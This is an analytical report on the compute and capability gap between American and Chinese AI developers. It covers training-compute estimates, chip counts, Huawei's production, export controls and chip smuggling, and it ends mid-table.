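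heise online's *DeepSeek*, citing the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the $5.6 million is probably only a small part of DeepSeek's total spending. SemiAnalysis put spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times the cost of the final run, though DeepSeek shares those servers with its parent company, a hedge fund. The two figures are compatible because the smaller one covers only repeating the final run with a known method, while the larger one is roughly the cost of owning a laboratory that can develop that method.

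American companies' budgets are easy to misuse in the same way. According to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, almost 1,800 times the $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek's training run. But at DeepSeek's price per operation, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $170 million, less than 2 per cent of Anthropic's spending in that quarter. Most of the rest presumably pays for experiments and for running models for customers.

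Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates a company's total compute from its electricity supply. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which converts to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. Dividing OpenAI's reported cloud spending by plausible rental prices gives a similar number. An H100 computes as fast as an H800, so in principle OpenAI's chips could have repeated the V3 training run in less than two hours.

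### Compute and capability

These estimates are not enough to measure a national lead, because compute alone does not determine capability. The table shows some of the models for which Epoch AI had both a compute estimate and a capability score in December 2025.

| Model | Country | Release | Training compute | Epoch's confidence in the estimate | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | US | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely | 125.8 |
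| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | Confident | 139.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | US | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | Likely | 141.6 |
| Grok 4 | US | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | China | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 145.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | US | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | Confident | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 150.0 |
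| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely | 145.1 |

xAI used about 120 times as many operations for Grok 4 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, yet Grok 4 scored only 2.4 points higher. This is not just a difference between the two countries. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and beat it with about an eighth of the compute.

In a rough calculation on thirteen models from 2025 in Epoch's table, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with only about two more ECI points, and compute accounted for about a sixth of the variation in scores. The true relationship is probably stronger, because errors in the compute estimates weaken the measured correlation and the models with the most compute weren't always the last released. Even so, nobody could have worked out the national lag from the table's compute figures.

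The table gives mixed evidence on whether Chinese developers get more out of each operation. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b matches DeepSeek-R1 in both compute and score, which suggests that they don't. But Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking, released eleven days before gpt-oss-120b, scored almost six points higher with the same compute, though Epoch's 90 per cent intervals for the two scores overlap slightly. OpenAI also wasn't trying to build its best possible model with gpt-oss-120b, and Chinese developers may have benefited more from distillation or from tuning their models to public tests.

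Outsiders can estimate training compute more confidently when a developer releases a model's weights, because the weights reveal how many parameters the model has. These developers often publish the amount of training text as well, so an outsider can use the operations formula. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, and Epoch labels their estimates "Confident" or "Likely". It labels its estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 "Speculative", and it gave no number for most other top American models.

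If Epoch AI's speculative figures were ten times too high, Grok 4 would still have used 12 times as many operations as Kimi K2 Thinking, so the conclusion that xAI's model was inefficient would still hold. But GPT-5 would have used only about 1.6 times as many, instead of 16 times. The evidence about compute is weakest for the American models that define the frontier, and it has become scarcer. Epoch AI says it has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. Its May 2026 table leaves the compute column blank for nearly every model released that year. One exception is Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, with 5.8 × 10^24 operations.

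### Anthropic's disclosure

A comment by the researcher Vladimir Nesov shows how one can estimate the training compute of a closed model, and how fragile the result is. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic used 3 × 10^26 operations to pretrain its first Claude Opus 4 models. Nesov first estimated that the models had about 650 billion active parameters, based on the cost of running them, which roughly indicates their size. Nesov then assumed about 120 training tokens per active parameter, or 78 trillion tokens in all, for which the operations formula gives 3.0 × 10^26.

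This method assumes that larger models are trained on more tokens. They also need more operations per token, so model size affects the compute estimate twice. Nesov now guesses 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens for each, which reduces the estimated model size by about 30 per cent and the estimated compute by three quarters, to about 7 × 10^25 operations.

Nesov changed the guess because of new information from Anthropic. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Nesov was commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), which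 adds that the totals include reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

Kaplan's data on older models show how capability can grow without much extra pretraining. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining. But they scored 130, 133 and 140.5 on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The gains must have come mostly from later training. This fits Epoch's estimates, in which 3.7 Sonnet used only about a fifth more compute than 3.5 Sonnet.

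机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one training run. But Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning. Training compute for a single model is therefore a poor measure of how much a country gains from having more chips. A laboratory with 16 times as many chips as its rival may train a model of the same size and use the remaining chips to find a better way of training it.

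Anthropic's disclosure covers "most" of its models, which may not include the largest ones. Nesov suspects that Mythos and Fable used more than 10^26 FLOPs. Applying the number to xAI or OpenAI would also be a mistake, because other companies may train their models less efficiently. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.

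The difference in training compute between the best American and Chinese models is probably smaller than many people assumed. If a Claude model from early 2026 took just under 10^26 operations to train, it used about 17 times as much compute as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, or about nine times as much if it took half that number. Comparing Grok 4 with Kimi K2 Thinking would have suggested a ratio of over 100.

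The disclosure also affects laws that use compute to define a frontier model. California's and New York's main AI safety laws set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25, which would cover more of its own models. Kimi K2.5 would fall below both thresholds if Epoch's estimate is right, although it was the best Chinese model on Epoch's scale when it was released.

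### Turning a compute ratio into months

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the amount falls by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, matching a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations last year would take about 10^25 today.

This rate makes it possible to express a compute deficit as time. Suppose Chinese developers know the same algorithms as American ones but can use only a tenth as much compute. They can match today's best American model once algorithms have become ten times as efficient. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year and the ratio of compute is R, the wait is

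months = 12 × log(R) / log(g)

With R = 10 and g = 6, the answer is 15.4 months. It depends heavily on the assumed rate of progress, as the table shows.

| Yearly improvement | Lag for a 3.5-fold deficit | Lag for a 10-fold deficit | Lag for a 16-fold deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 14 months | 25 months | 30 months |
| 6-fold | 8 months | 15 months | 19 months |
| 13-fold | 6 months | 11 months | 13 months |
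| 27-fold | 5 months | 8 months | 10 months |

At sixfold progress a year, a tenfold compute deficit implies a lag of 15 months. Epoch puts the average lag of Chinese models at seven months, which corresponds to a deficit of only 2.8 times. If the real deficit is tenfold, something else must make up the remaining factor of 3.5.

Part of the answer may be that the calculation ignores growth in the size of training runs. According to Epoch AI, the compute used in frontier runs grew by a factor of four to five each year, at least until early 2025. American developers a year earlier therefore had both worse algorithms and smaller runs. Multiplying 4.5-fold growth in compute by the sixfold gain from algorithms gives a 27-fold yearly improvement, so a tenfold deficit puts China about eight months behind. This is the better calculation for a backward-looking lag, as long as runs in both countries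 keep growing at that pace. Kaplan's statement makes it doubtful that they did in 2026, at least at Anthropic. If runs have stopped growing, the 15-month estimate applies again.

The deficit may also be less than tenfold, since outsiders have tended to overestimate the training compute of American models. A 3.5-fold deficit would produce a lag of about eight months even if training runs didn't grow.

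Distillation is another possible explanation, and ChinaTalk considers it the main one. The think tank IFP derived a 13-month lag from the sixteenfold difference in total compute, which implies a yearly improvement of roughly 13-fold, between the two rates above. IFP then used the few published experiments on distillation, including DeepSeek's with R1, to estimate that it shortens the lag by about six and a half months, which brings the prediction close to the observed lag. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because total compute differs from the compute of one run and because growing training runs can explain much of the same difference without distillation.

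ChinaTalk thinks Chinese developers also save money by waiting. American laboratories pay high prices for new training data and practice tasks, which suppliers often sell more cheaply and more widely months later.

Chinese developers may also have kept the lag small by finding better algorithms. DeepSeek's large saving over Llama 3.1 shows that they sometimes use compute much more efficiently than an American competitor. ChinaTalk doubts this explanation, arguing that laboratories with more chips can run more experiments and that the best Chinese ideas spread to American companies too. The second argument seems right for published methods, since DeepSeek described its methods openly and an American company could adopt them within months. Closed American laboratories publish much less, so the calculation above may be too generous to China in giving both countries the same algorithms. Any delay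 in learning American methods would lengthen the predicted lag.

Finally, progress may have sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined OpenAI's figures for how well thirteen of its models predict a fixed set of the company's code. The prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. If algorithms now become six times as efficient every six months instead of every year, a tenfold deficit in compute amounts to a lag of less than eight months, even if training runs don't grow.

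But better prediction can come from more compute as well as from better algorithms, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that measures of capability have not sped up as much. The sixfold estimate dates from 2025, before this acceleration. Using it for a model released in late 2026 may overstate how many months a shortage of compute sets Chinese developers back, but it is still unclear by how much.

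## Counting each country's AI chips

To convert a country's compute deficit into a lag in months, analysts must first estimate the deficit, which requires counting the country's chips. Recent estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power range from about 5 to 15 per cent. Much of the difference comes from how analysts decide which country a chip belongs to. For example, an American company may own a chip that is located in Malaysia and used by a Chinese customer.

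### The H100-equivalent

Counting every chip equally would be misleading, because the newest ones are many times faster than those from a few years ago. Researchers therefore convert them into *H100-equivalents* (H100e), multiples of the speed of the H100, a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains, the calculation uses each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic:

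H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's peak speed / H100's peak speed)

Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Some chips, such as Huawei's Ascend 910C, don't support 8-bit arithmetic, so Epoch AI compares their 16-bit speeds instead. By that measure, a 910C counts as 0.76 H100e.

The unit ignores how fast a chip can read data from memory. Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT can do about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and read 4 trillion bytes a second from memory. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token. If the chip ran this model, reading those parameters at one byte each would take about 9 milliseconds and the arithmetic less than a tenth of a millisecond, so the chip would spend over 99 per cent of its time waiting for data. (The example ignores that the whole model needs several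 chips.) Operators shorten the wait by serving many users at once, since one reading of the parameters can serve all of them, but memory speed is still often the bottleneck.

Ignoring memory can distort a national total. Nvidia designed the H20, which has slow arithmetic but fast memory, for sale in China under American export rules. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025 and counts them as 224,000 H100e. But it also says an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models. For that purpose, the H20s would be worth at least 1.5 million H100s, more than six times the H100e figure.

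Epoch AI considers the unit most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit. In November 2026 it introduced a separate index for running models, which includes memory and communication between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents, as measured by this index, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

The unit also doesn't account for software. Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. In this unit, 100,000 Ascend 910C chips equal 76,000 H100s, but they would probably have been less useful to DeepSeek.

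### Estimating the world total

Epoch AI first estimates how many chips were sold. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI chips every quarter but doesn't regularly publish how many of each type it sold, so Epoch combines the revenue with estimated prices and Nvidia's statements about which chips it was shipping. If Nvidia earned $30 billion in a quarter from B300 chips at $40,000 each, it sold 750,000 of them. At $35,000 each, it sold about 857,000, so an error in the price leads to a similar percentage error in the count.

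Epoch AI can check this model against Nvidia's disclosure that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next. Epoch's *AI Chip Sales* also covers Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and draws on analysts' estimates and press reports as well as company statements.

The total was about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but many of these chips weren't running yet. Nvidia may record a sale when it ships chips to a server manufacturer, months before anyone uses them. Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million H100e were operating at the end of the year if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

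### Owners, locations and users

Epoch AI divides these sales among the companies that own the chips, using financial accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own research on large data centers. It estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent, less than any one of the five. This figure leaves out smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and chips designed by Chinese companies other than Huawei.

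An older Epoch AI dataset lists individual *clusters*, groups of chips connected so they can work on the same task. In 2025, about 75 per cent of the computing power in this dataset was in the United States and 15 per cent in China, but it covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total. In a note that uses Epoch's data, the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound because so little is known about China's data centers.

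The 15 per cent share could still be too high. If Epoch found 30 per cent of the computing power in China and 10 per cent elsewhere, China's true share would be about 6 per cent. If it found only 5 per cent in China and the same 10 per cent elsewhere, the true share would be about 26 per cent. A sample this small gives a reliable national share only if clusters in China are as easy to find as those elsewhere.

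In October 2026, Epoch AI introduced a database that uses customs records to estimate where imported chips ended up and adds the chips that countries make themselves. According to Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

Customs records can include shipments missing from large companies' accounts, but two countries may record the same trade differently. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. An estimate based only on the Malaysian records would count more of these servers in Malaysia and fewer in China.

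ChinaTalk instead tried to count all the chips that Chinese companies can use, wherever they are. It added four sources:

| Source of computing power | Best estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips that Chinese companies use abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
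| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14 per cent of the world's 20 million H100e. The largest source is also the hardest to estimate, because the big American cloud companies would not tell ChinaTalk how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers.

ChinaTalk made a second estimate, based on how many chips China would need to train its models and serve their users. The two researchers worked separately and arrived at almost the same number. Their agreement is encouraging, but it could be partly luck because both had to guess at important inputs.

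### A rented data center in Malaysia

In June 2025, Fortune (2025) described a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data. They planned to build AI models there on rented Nvidia servers and take the finished models home. Malaysia's government said it was checking such reports.

Suppose a Chinese company rents 10,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia. A B200 counts as 2.5 H100e, so the company is using 25,000 H100e. The table shows which country each method would count them toward, depending on who owns the data center.

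| Method | If a Malaysian company owns the chips | If an American company owns the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | World total, no country | World total, no country |
| Ownership | Neither the United States nor China | United States |
| Clusters | Malaysia, if Epoch knows of the site | Malaysia, if Epoch knows of the site |
| Imports | Malaysia | Malaysia |
| Users | China | China |

Only the count by user includes these chips in China's total. The last column resembles a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor, the largest item in ChinaTalk's estimate of foreign capacity. The cluster involves ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and the American company Oracle.

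ChinaTalk seems too pessimistic in doubting that Chinese companies can use their foreign capacity for large training runs. Its concern is that data take too long to travel between the sites and China, but during training the chips only need fast connections to one another, and the engineers in the Wall Street Journal's report carried their data by plane. A bigger limitation is probably that the million H100e are scattered across many sites, so no single run could use them all.

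### Why the shares range from 5 to 15 per cent

A rough calculation reconciles most of the estimates. Epoch's ownership figure, just over 5 per cent of the world's 20 million H100e, is about 1.1 million. Chips from the smaller Chinese designers it omits add about 200,000, by ChinaTalk's count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in another 660,000 by the end of 2025. Together these make almost 2 million, or 10 per cent of the world total. Adding the million H100e that Chinese companies use abroad brings the share to about 15 per cent.

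The 10 per cent figure matches the import database partly by chance, because the database covers a longer period and smuggled servers count toward China only if they leave a trace in the records Epoch uses. The 15 per cent figure also matches the cluster dataset by chance, since that dataset lists chips rented in Malaysia under Malaysia.

An estimate's date also matters because the world total has grown so fast. It roughly tripled in 2025, and China's share by ownership has fallen over time. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a total of just over 15 million, but by April Epoch was using 20 million. Dividing the same 1.1 million Chinese H100e by the January total gives 7 per cent instead of 5 or 6.

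A speech published by China's National Data Administration put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, according to a reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. If the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, which is between the ownership estimate and the one that adds smuggled chips. If it is for 8-bit arithmetic, it equals only 0.8 million.

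The count by user is the most relevant for predicting how good China's models will be, because a laboratory can train on chips it rents as well as chips it owns, but it is also the least certain. A count by location suits questions about electricity supply or which government could seize the chips.

### How many chips Huawei makes

China's domestic supply comes mostly from Huawei, which accounts for more than three quarters of the Chinese-designed computing power in ChinaTalk's estimate. Epoch estimated in a September report that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and would make 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia sold about 4.5 million chips in 2025, and Epoch expects it to sell 5.9 million in 2026.

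The gap in computing power is much larger. Huawei's 2026 output equals 880,000 H100 equivalents and Nvidia's equals 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. At the end of Epoch's uncertainty range most favorable to Huawei, the figure is still only 6 per cent. The Council on Foreign Relations separately estimated about 4 per cent for 2026 and 2 per cent for 2027, on assumptions generous to Huawei.

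Epoch based the 2026 estimate on how much memory Huawei can obtain. Most leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. American rules restrict its sale to China, and Chinese manufacturers are only starting to make it in quantity. The last column of the table converts Epoch's chip counts to H100e, at about 0.5 for each Ascend 950 and 0.76 for each 910C.

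| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM | 40,000 |

Chips with foreign memory provide more than 40 per cent of this computing power, and Epoch expects the stockpile of that memory to run out in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch acknowledges that its smuggling figures are speculative, but its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips.

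Huawei compares somewhat better with Nvidia on memory speed than on arithmetic. Measured by memory speed, its 2028 output from Chinese HBM would be about 3 per cent of Nvidia's. At the $20,000 price Epoch assumes, the Ascend 950DT offers as much memory speed per dollar as a $40,000 B300. Huawei's chips may therefore be more useful for running models than their H100e rating suggests, if the software works well.

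Even with more memory, Huawei's output would eventually be limited by its manufacturer, SMIC. Export controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced chip-making machines, and Epoch expects it to fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as Nvidia's manufacturer through 2030. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, no more than 18 per cent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

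Imports could change China's supply much faster than domestic production could. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so three million of them would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's entire output for 2026.

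### Huawei's data center at Horinger

Production estimates depend on what companies and analysts disclose. Satellite images give researchers another way to estimate China's computing power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applies this method to a data center in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest in China.

Cottier and Bye began with the cooling equipment. Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling units on a building indicate how much power its computers can draw. They identified the type, size and number of these units and estimated how much heat they could remove. They excluded one zone whose buildings had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. The remaining four finished buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Two cross-checks, reported in Xataka's *China tiene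 la energía, pero no los chips*, gave similar results. The site's electrical substation can supply 304 megawatts and its backup generators 230 megawatts.

Cottier and Bye then checked which buildings were running. One image showed what appeared to be water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, some fans had colored blurs, a sign that they were spinning. Cottier and Bye concluded that three of the four buildings were operating. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) assumes that about 76 per cent of the server space is in use, based on a figure for the surrounding district, and estimates the power of the three buildings at 170 megawatts.

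Satellite images don't show the chips, so Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei installed the models it was selling four months before each building opened. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100 equivalents in total. The 90 per cent range is 36,000 to 141,000.

The world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power as the three buildings. Differences in electricity supply explain only part of this gap. Xataka cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing per unit of electricity. With those chips, the three buildings would provide about 200,000 H100e, less than a fifth of Colossus 2's computing power.

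The result is useful evidence of one site's size but only a weak check on Huawei's production, because the mix of chips comes from Epoch's own sales estimates. If Huawei had sold fewer 910C chips than Epoch believes, some racks at Horinger might hold older chips or stand empty, and the satellite images would look the same. The site would use about 11 per cent of the 910C chips that Epoch estimates Huawei had sold by March 2026.

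Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, when a building with newer Ascend chips should open. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at its own data center in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That would be about 80,000 H100e, and half as many 950DT chips as Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026.

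### From chips to the best model

Most AI chips aren't used by the companies that build the best models. Epoch estimates that the five American developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. About half of Google's AI computing power goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses many of its chips to recommend posts and advertisements to its users. ChinaTalk attributes about 32 per cent of China's computing power to recommendations, surveillance, military uses and an allowance for unknown uses.

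A national ratio can therefore differ greatly from the ratio between two laboratories. OpenAI alone used about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, more than the 1.1 million that, by Epoch's count, all Chinese companies combined owned. But a Chinese company that concentrated its chips on one model could narrow the gap with an American rival that also needed chips to serve hundreds of millions of users.

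The choice of count also changes the lag predicted by the formula in the previous section. The United States has about seven times as much computing power as China according to the import database, and at least 14 times as much according to the ownership estimate. If algorithms and the size of training runs together improve 27-fold a year, the predicted lag is about 7 months with the first ratio and 10 with the second. If they improve sixfold a year, it is about 13 and 18 months, respectively. These predictions treat a country's whole stock of chips as if it determined the size of its largest training run.

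But a training run of 10^26 operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took, needs only a small part of the stock. If the chips at Horinger could reach the 33 per cent utilisation that DeepSeek achieved with V3, the site could do that many operations in about six weeks. Huawei's weaker software would probably make the run slower. Even so, the chip count doesn't rule out a Chinese model trained with as much compute as most of Anthropic's.

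A laboratory's remaining chips can run experiments and copies of the finished model. With ten times as many chips as a rival, it can run ten times as many copies to serve customers or help with research. Two countries' models could score equally well on every benchmark while one country could run ten times as many AI agents.

The most useful figure for comparing developers would be the number of chips each can use. Epoch AI began publishing such estimates in autumn 2026, but only for the five largest American developers. Plans like DeepSeek's give some idea of the figures for Chinese developers, but they don't show how many chips a company already rents or how many it uses for research.

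## What export controls and distillation reports reveal

Chinese developers use American-designed chips, and American agencies accuse them of training their models on the outputs of American models. When the US government or an American company restricts access to the chips or the outputs, later Chinese models give some evidence of how much their developers needed them. This evidence is hard to interpret because the restrictions have been incomplete and several were introduced at about the same time.

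### The rules since 2022

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that were very fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia then designed the H800, which matched the H100 at arithmetic but exchanged data more slowly, and sold it in China legally. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes the export rules, replaced the test of connection speed with a limit on *performance density*, a chip's computing power relative to its size, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. The H800 exceeded the new limit.

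Later decisions loosened the controls as well as tightening them.

| Date | American decision | What it meant for Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on the fastest chips and on chipmaking tools | They could still buy the H800 |
| October 2023 | Controls based on performance density | They lost the H800 and could buy the slower H20 |
| April 2025 | License requirement for the H20 | Nvidia's legal sales stopped |
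| July 2025 | Promise to license the H20 | Sales could resume, but Chinese regulators discouraged buyers |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X | They could hope for stronger chips than the H20 |
| November 2026 | License requirement for large-scale remote access | They could lose the chips they rent abroad |

The H20 was off the market for only about three months, too short to affect any model noticeably. The January 2026 decision, described in Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, ended a policy of refusing nearly all applications for chips of that strength. The rule, published in the Federal Register, also requires an independent laboratory to check every shipment and applicants to list remote users in China.

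Renting computing power was the largest gap in the export controls. The 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China, wherever the chips were going. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the rule did not expressly say whether this covered a foreign data center that kept the chips and sold Chinese customers time on them. Older BIS guidance, quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), had put computing services outside the export rules. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast from January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis described ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle, Google and other American cloud companies.

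BIS now holds that the 2023 rule already covered some of this renting, but companies had behaved as if it didn't. Chinese models from 2023 to 2026 therefore show what happens when developers struggle to own the best American chips but can still use them.

The rule of 19 November 2026 is the first serious attempt to restrict the use of chips. It applies when a data center outside the United States gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's peak speed. That equals 758 H100s. Existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a license, and BIS will decide applications case by case.

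DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, about 2.7 times the threshold. Repeating that run on 758 H100s would take about five months instead of two, and a run of 10^26 operations at the same efficiency would take more than 12 years. A Chinese company that stays under the threshold can still run experiments and serve some customers, but it can't train a very large model. The rule doesn't cover chips inside the United States, since they haven't been exported.

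The official aim of US export controls is broader than keeping a lead of some number of months. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the 2022 and 2023 rules as restricting China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make the ones critical for military advantage. A Chinese chatbot that scores nearly as well as an American one therefore doesn't by itself show that the rules failed at their stated purpose.

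### Two readings of DeepSeek R1

Many people took R1's release in January 2025 as proof that the export controls had failed. In December 2024, The Wire China's *Chinese AI Companies Are Catching Up Despite U.S. Restrictions* (2024) had already reported that experts considered the leading Chinese models on a par with their American rivals. R1 seemed to confirm this, because OpenAI's o1 had reached the same level only about a month earlier.

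The other reading is that R1 showed a gap in the first version of the rules. DeepSeek used H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. On this view, DeepSeek trained R1 on stockpiled chips, and the tighter rule would limit the company only as those chips became outdated and it couldn't replace them.

Later models fit neither reading well. On Epoch AI's scale, the lag grew from about four months in April 2025 to more than nine in January 2026, just before Moonshot released Kimi K2.5. The gap should have stayed closed if the controls had simply failed. If China had been relying on stockpiled chips, the gap should have kept widening as they aged, yet in July 2026 Kimi K3 was only four to five months behind on scaling01's estimate.

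Training compute gives the stockpile reading some support. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took only 45 per cent more compute to train than R1 had a year earlier, while American training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year. Slow growth would be expected if developers were short of chips. But the two models come from different companies, and a company may also keep its training runs small because it has found better uses for the computing power.

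R1 was a poor test of export controls because the training run was so small. The chips that Epoch estimates were smuggled into China by the end of 2025 would fill more than 300 clusters like the 2,048-chip one that trained V3. No realistic control could keep a determined company from getting 2,048 chips. Controls can make it harder to get the tens or hundreds of thousands that a laboratory needs for experiments, larger runs and millions of users, but R1 gave little evidence about whether they do.

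The people who pointed to the H800s were right about where DeepSeek's chips came from, but too optimistic if they expected the 2023 rule to cut off Chinese companies' supply of chips. By the time the H800s were aging, those companies had H20s, smuggled chips and rented ones.

### Smuggling and its value in months

Estimates of smuggling are rough. ChinaTalk's range runs from about 0.2 to 1.3 million H100e, and Epoch's 660,000 falls inside it.

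Customs records and court cases produce much smaller numbers because each covers only part of the trade. Juniewicz found about $3 billion of apparent smuggling through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. If a server with eight chips costs $300,000, that would buy 10,000 servers, or 80,000 chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case against a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, less than 1 per cent of Epoch's estimate. Prosecutions prove that smuggling happens, but they cover only the smugglers the authorities catch.

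Accusations against individual laboratories are harder to interpret. The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of having access to Nvidia's GB300s, which are subject to export controls. "Access" could mean using smuggled chips in China or renting chips abroad, and renting them abroad wasn't clearly illegal at the time.

The formula that converts a compute ratio into months can be used to estimate roughly how much time each supply of chips saves Chinese developers. ChinaTalk's estimates add up to about 2.84 million H100e, or 2.39 million without the smuggled chips, a ratio of 1.19. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, Chinese developers would need about 1.2 months to make up for losing the smuggled chips. The last column of the table uses the 27-fold yearly improvement that results if training runs also keep growing.

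| Supply that Chinese developers lose | H100e lost | Extra lag at 6-fold progress | Extra lag at 27-fold progress |
|---|---|---|---|
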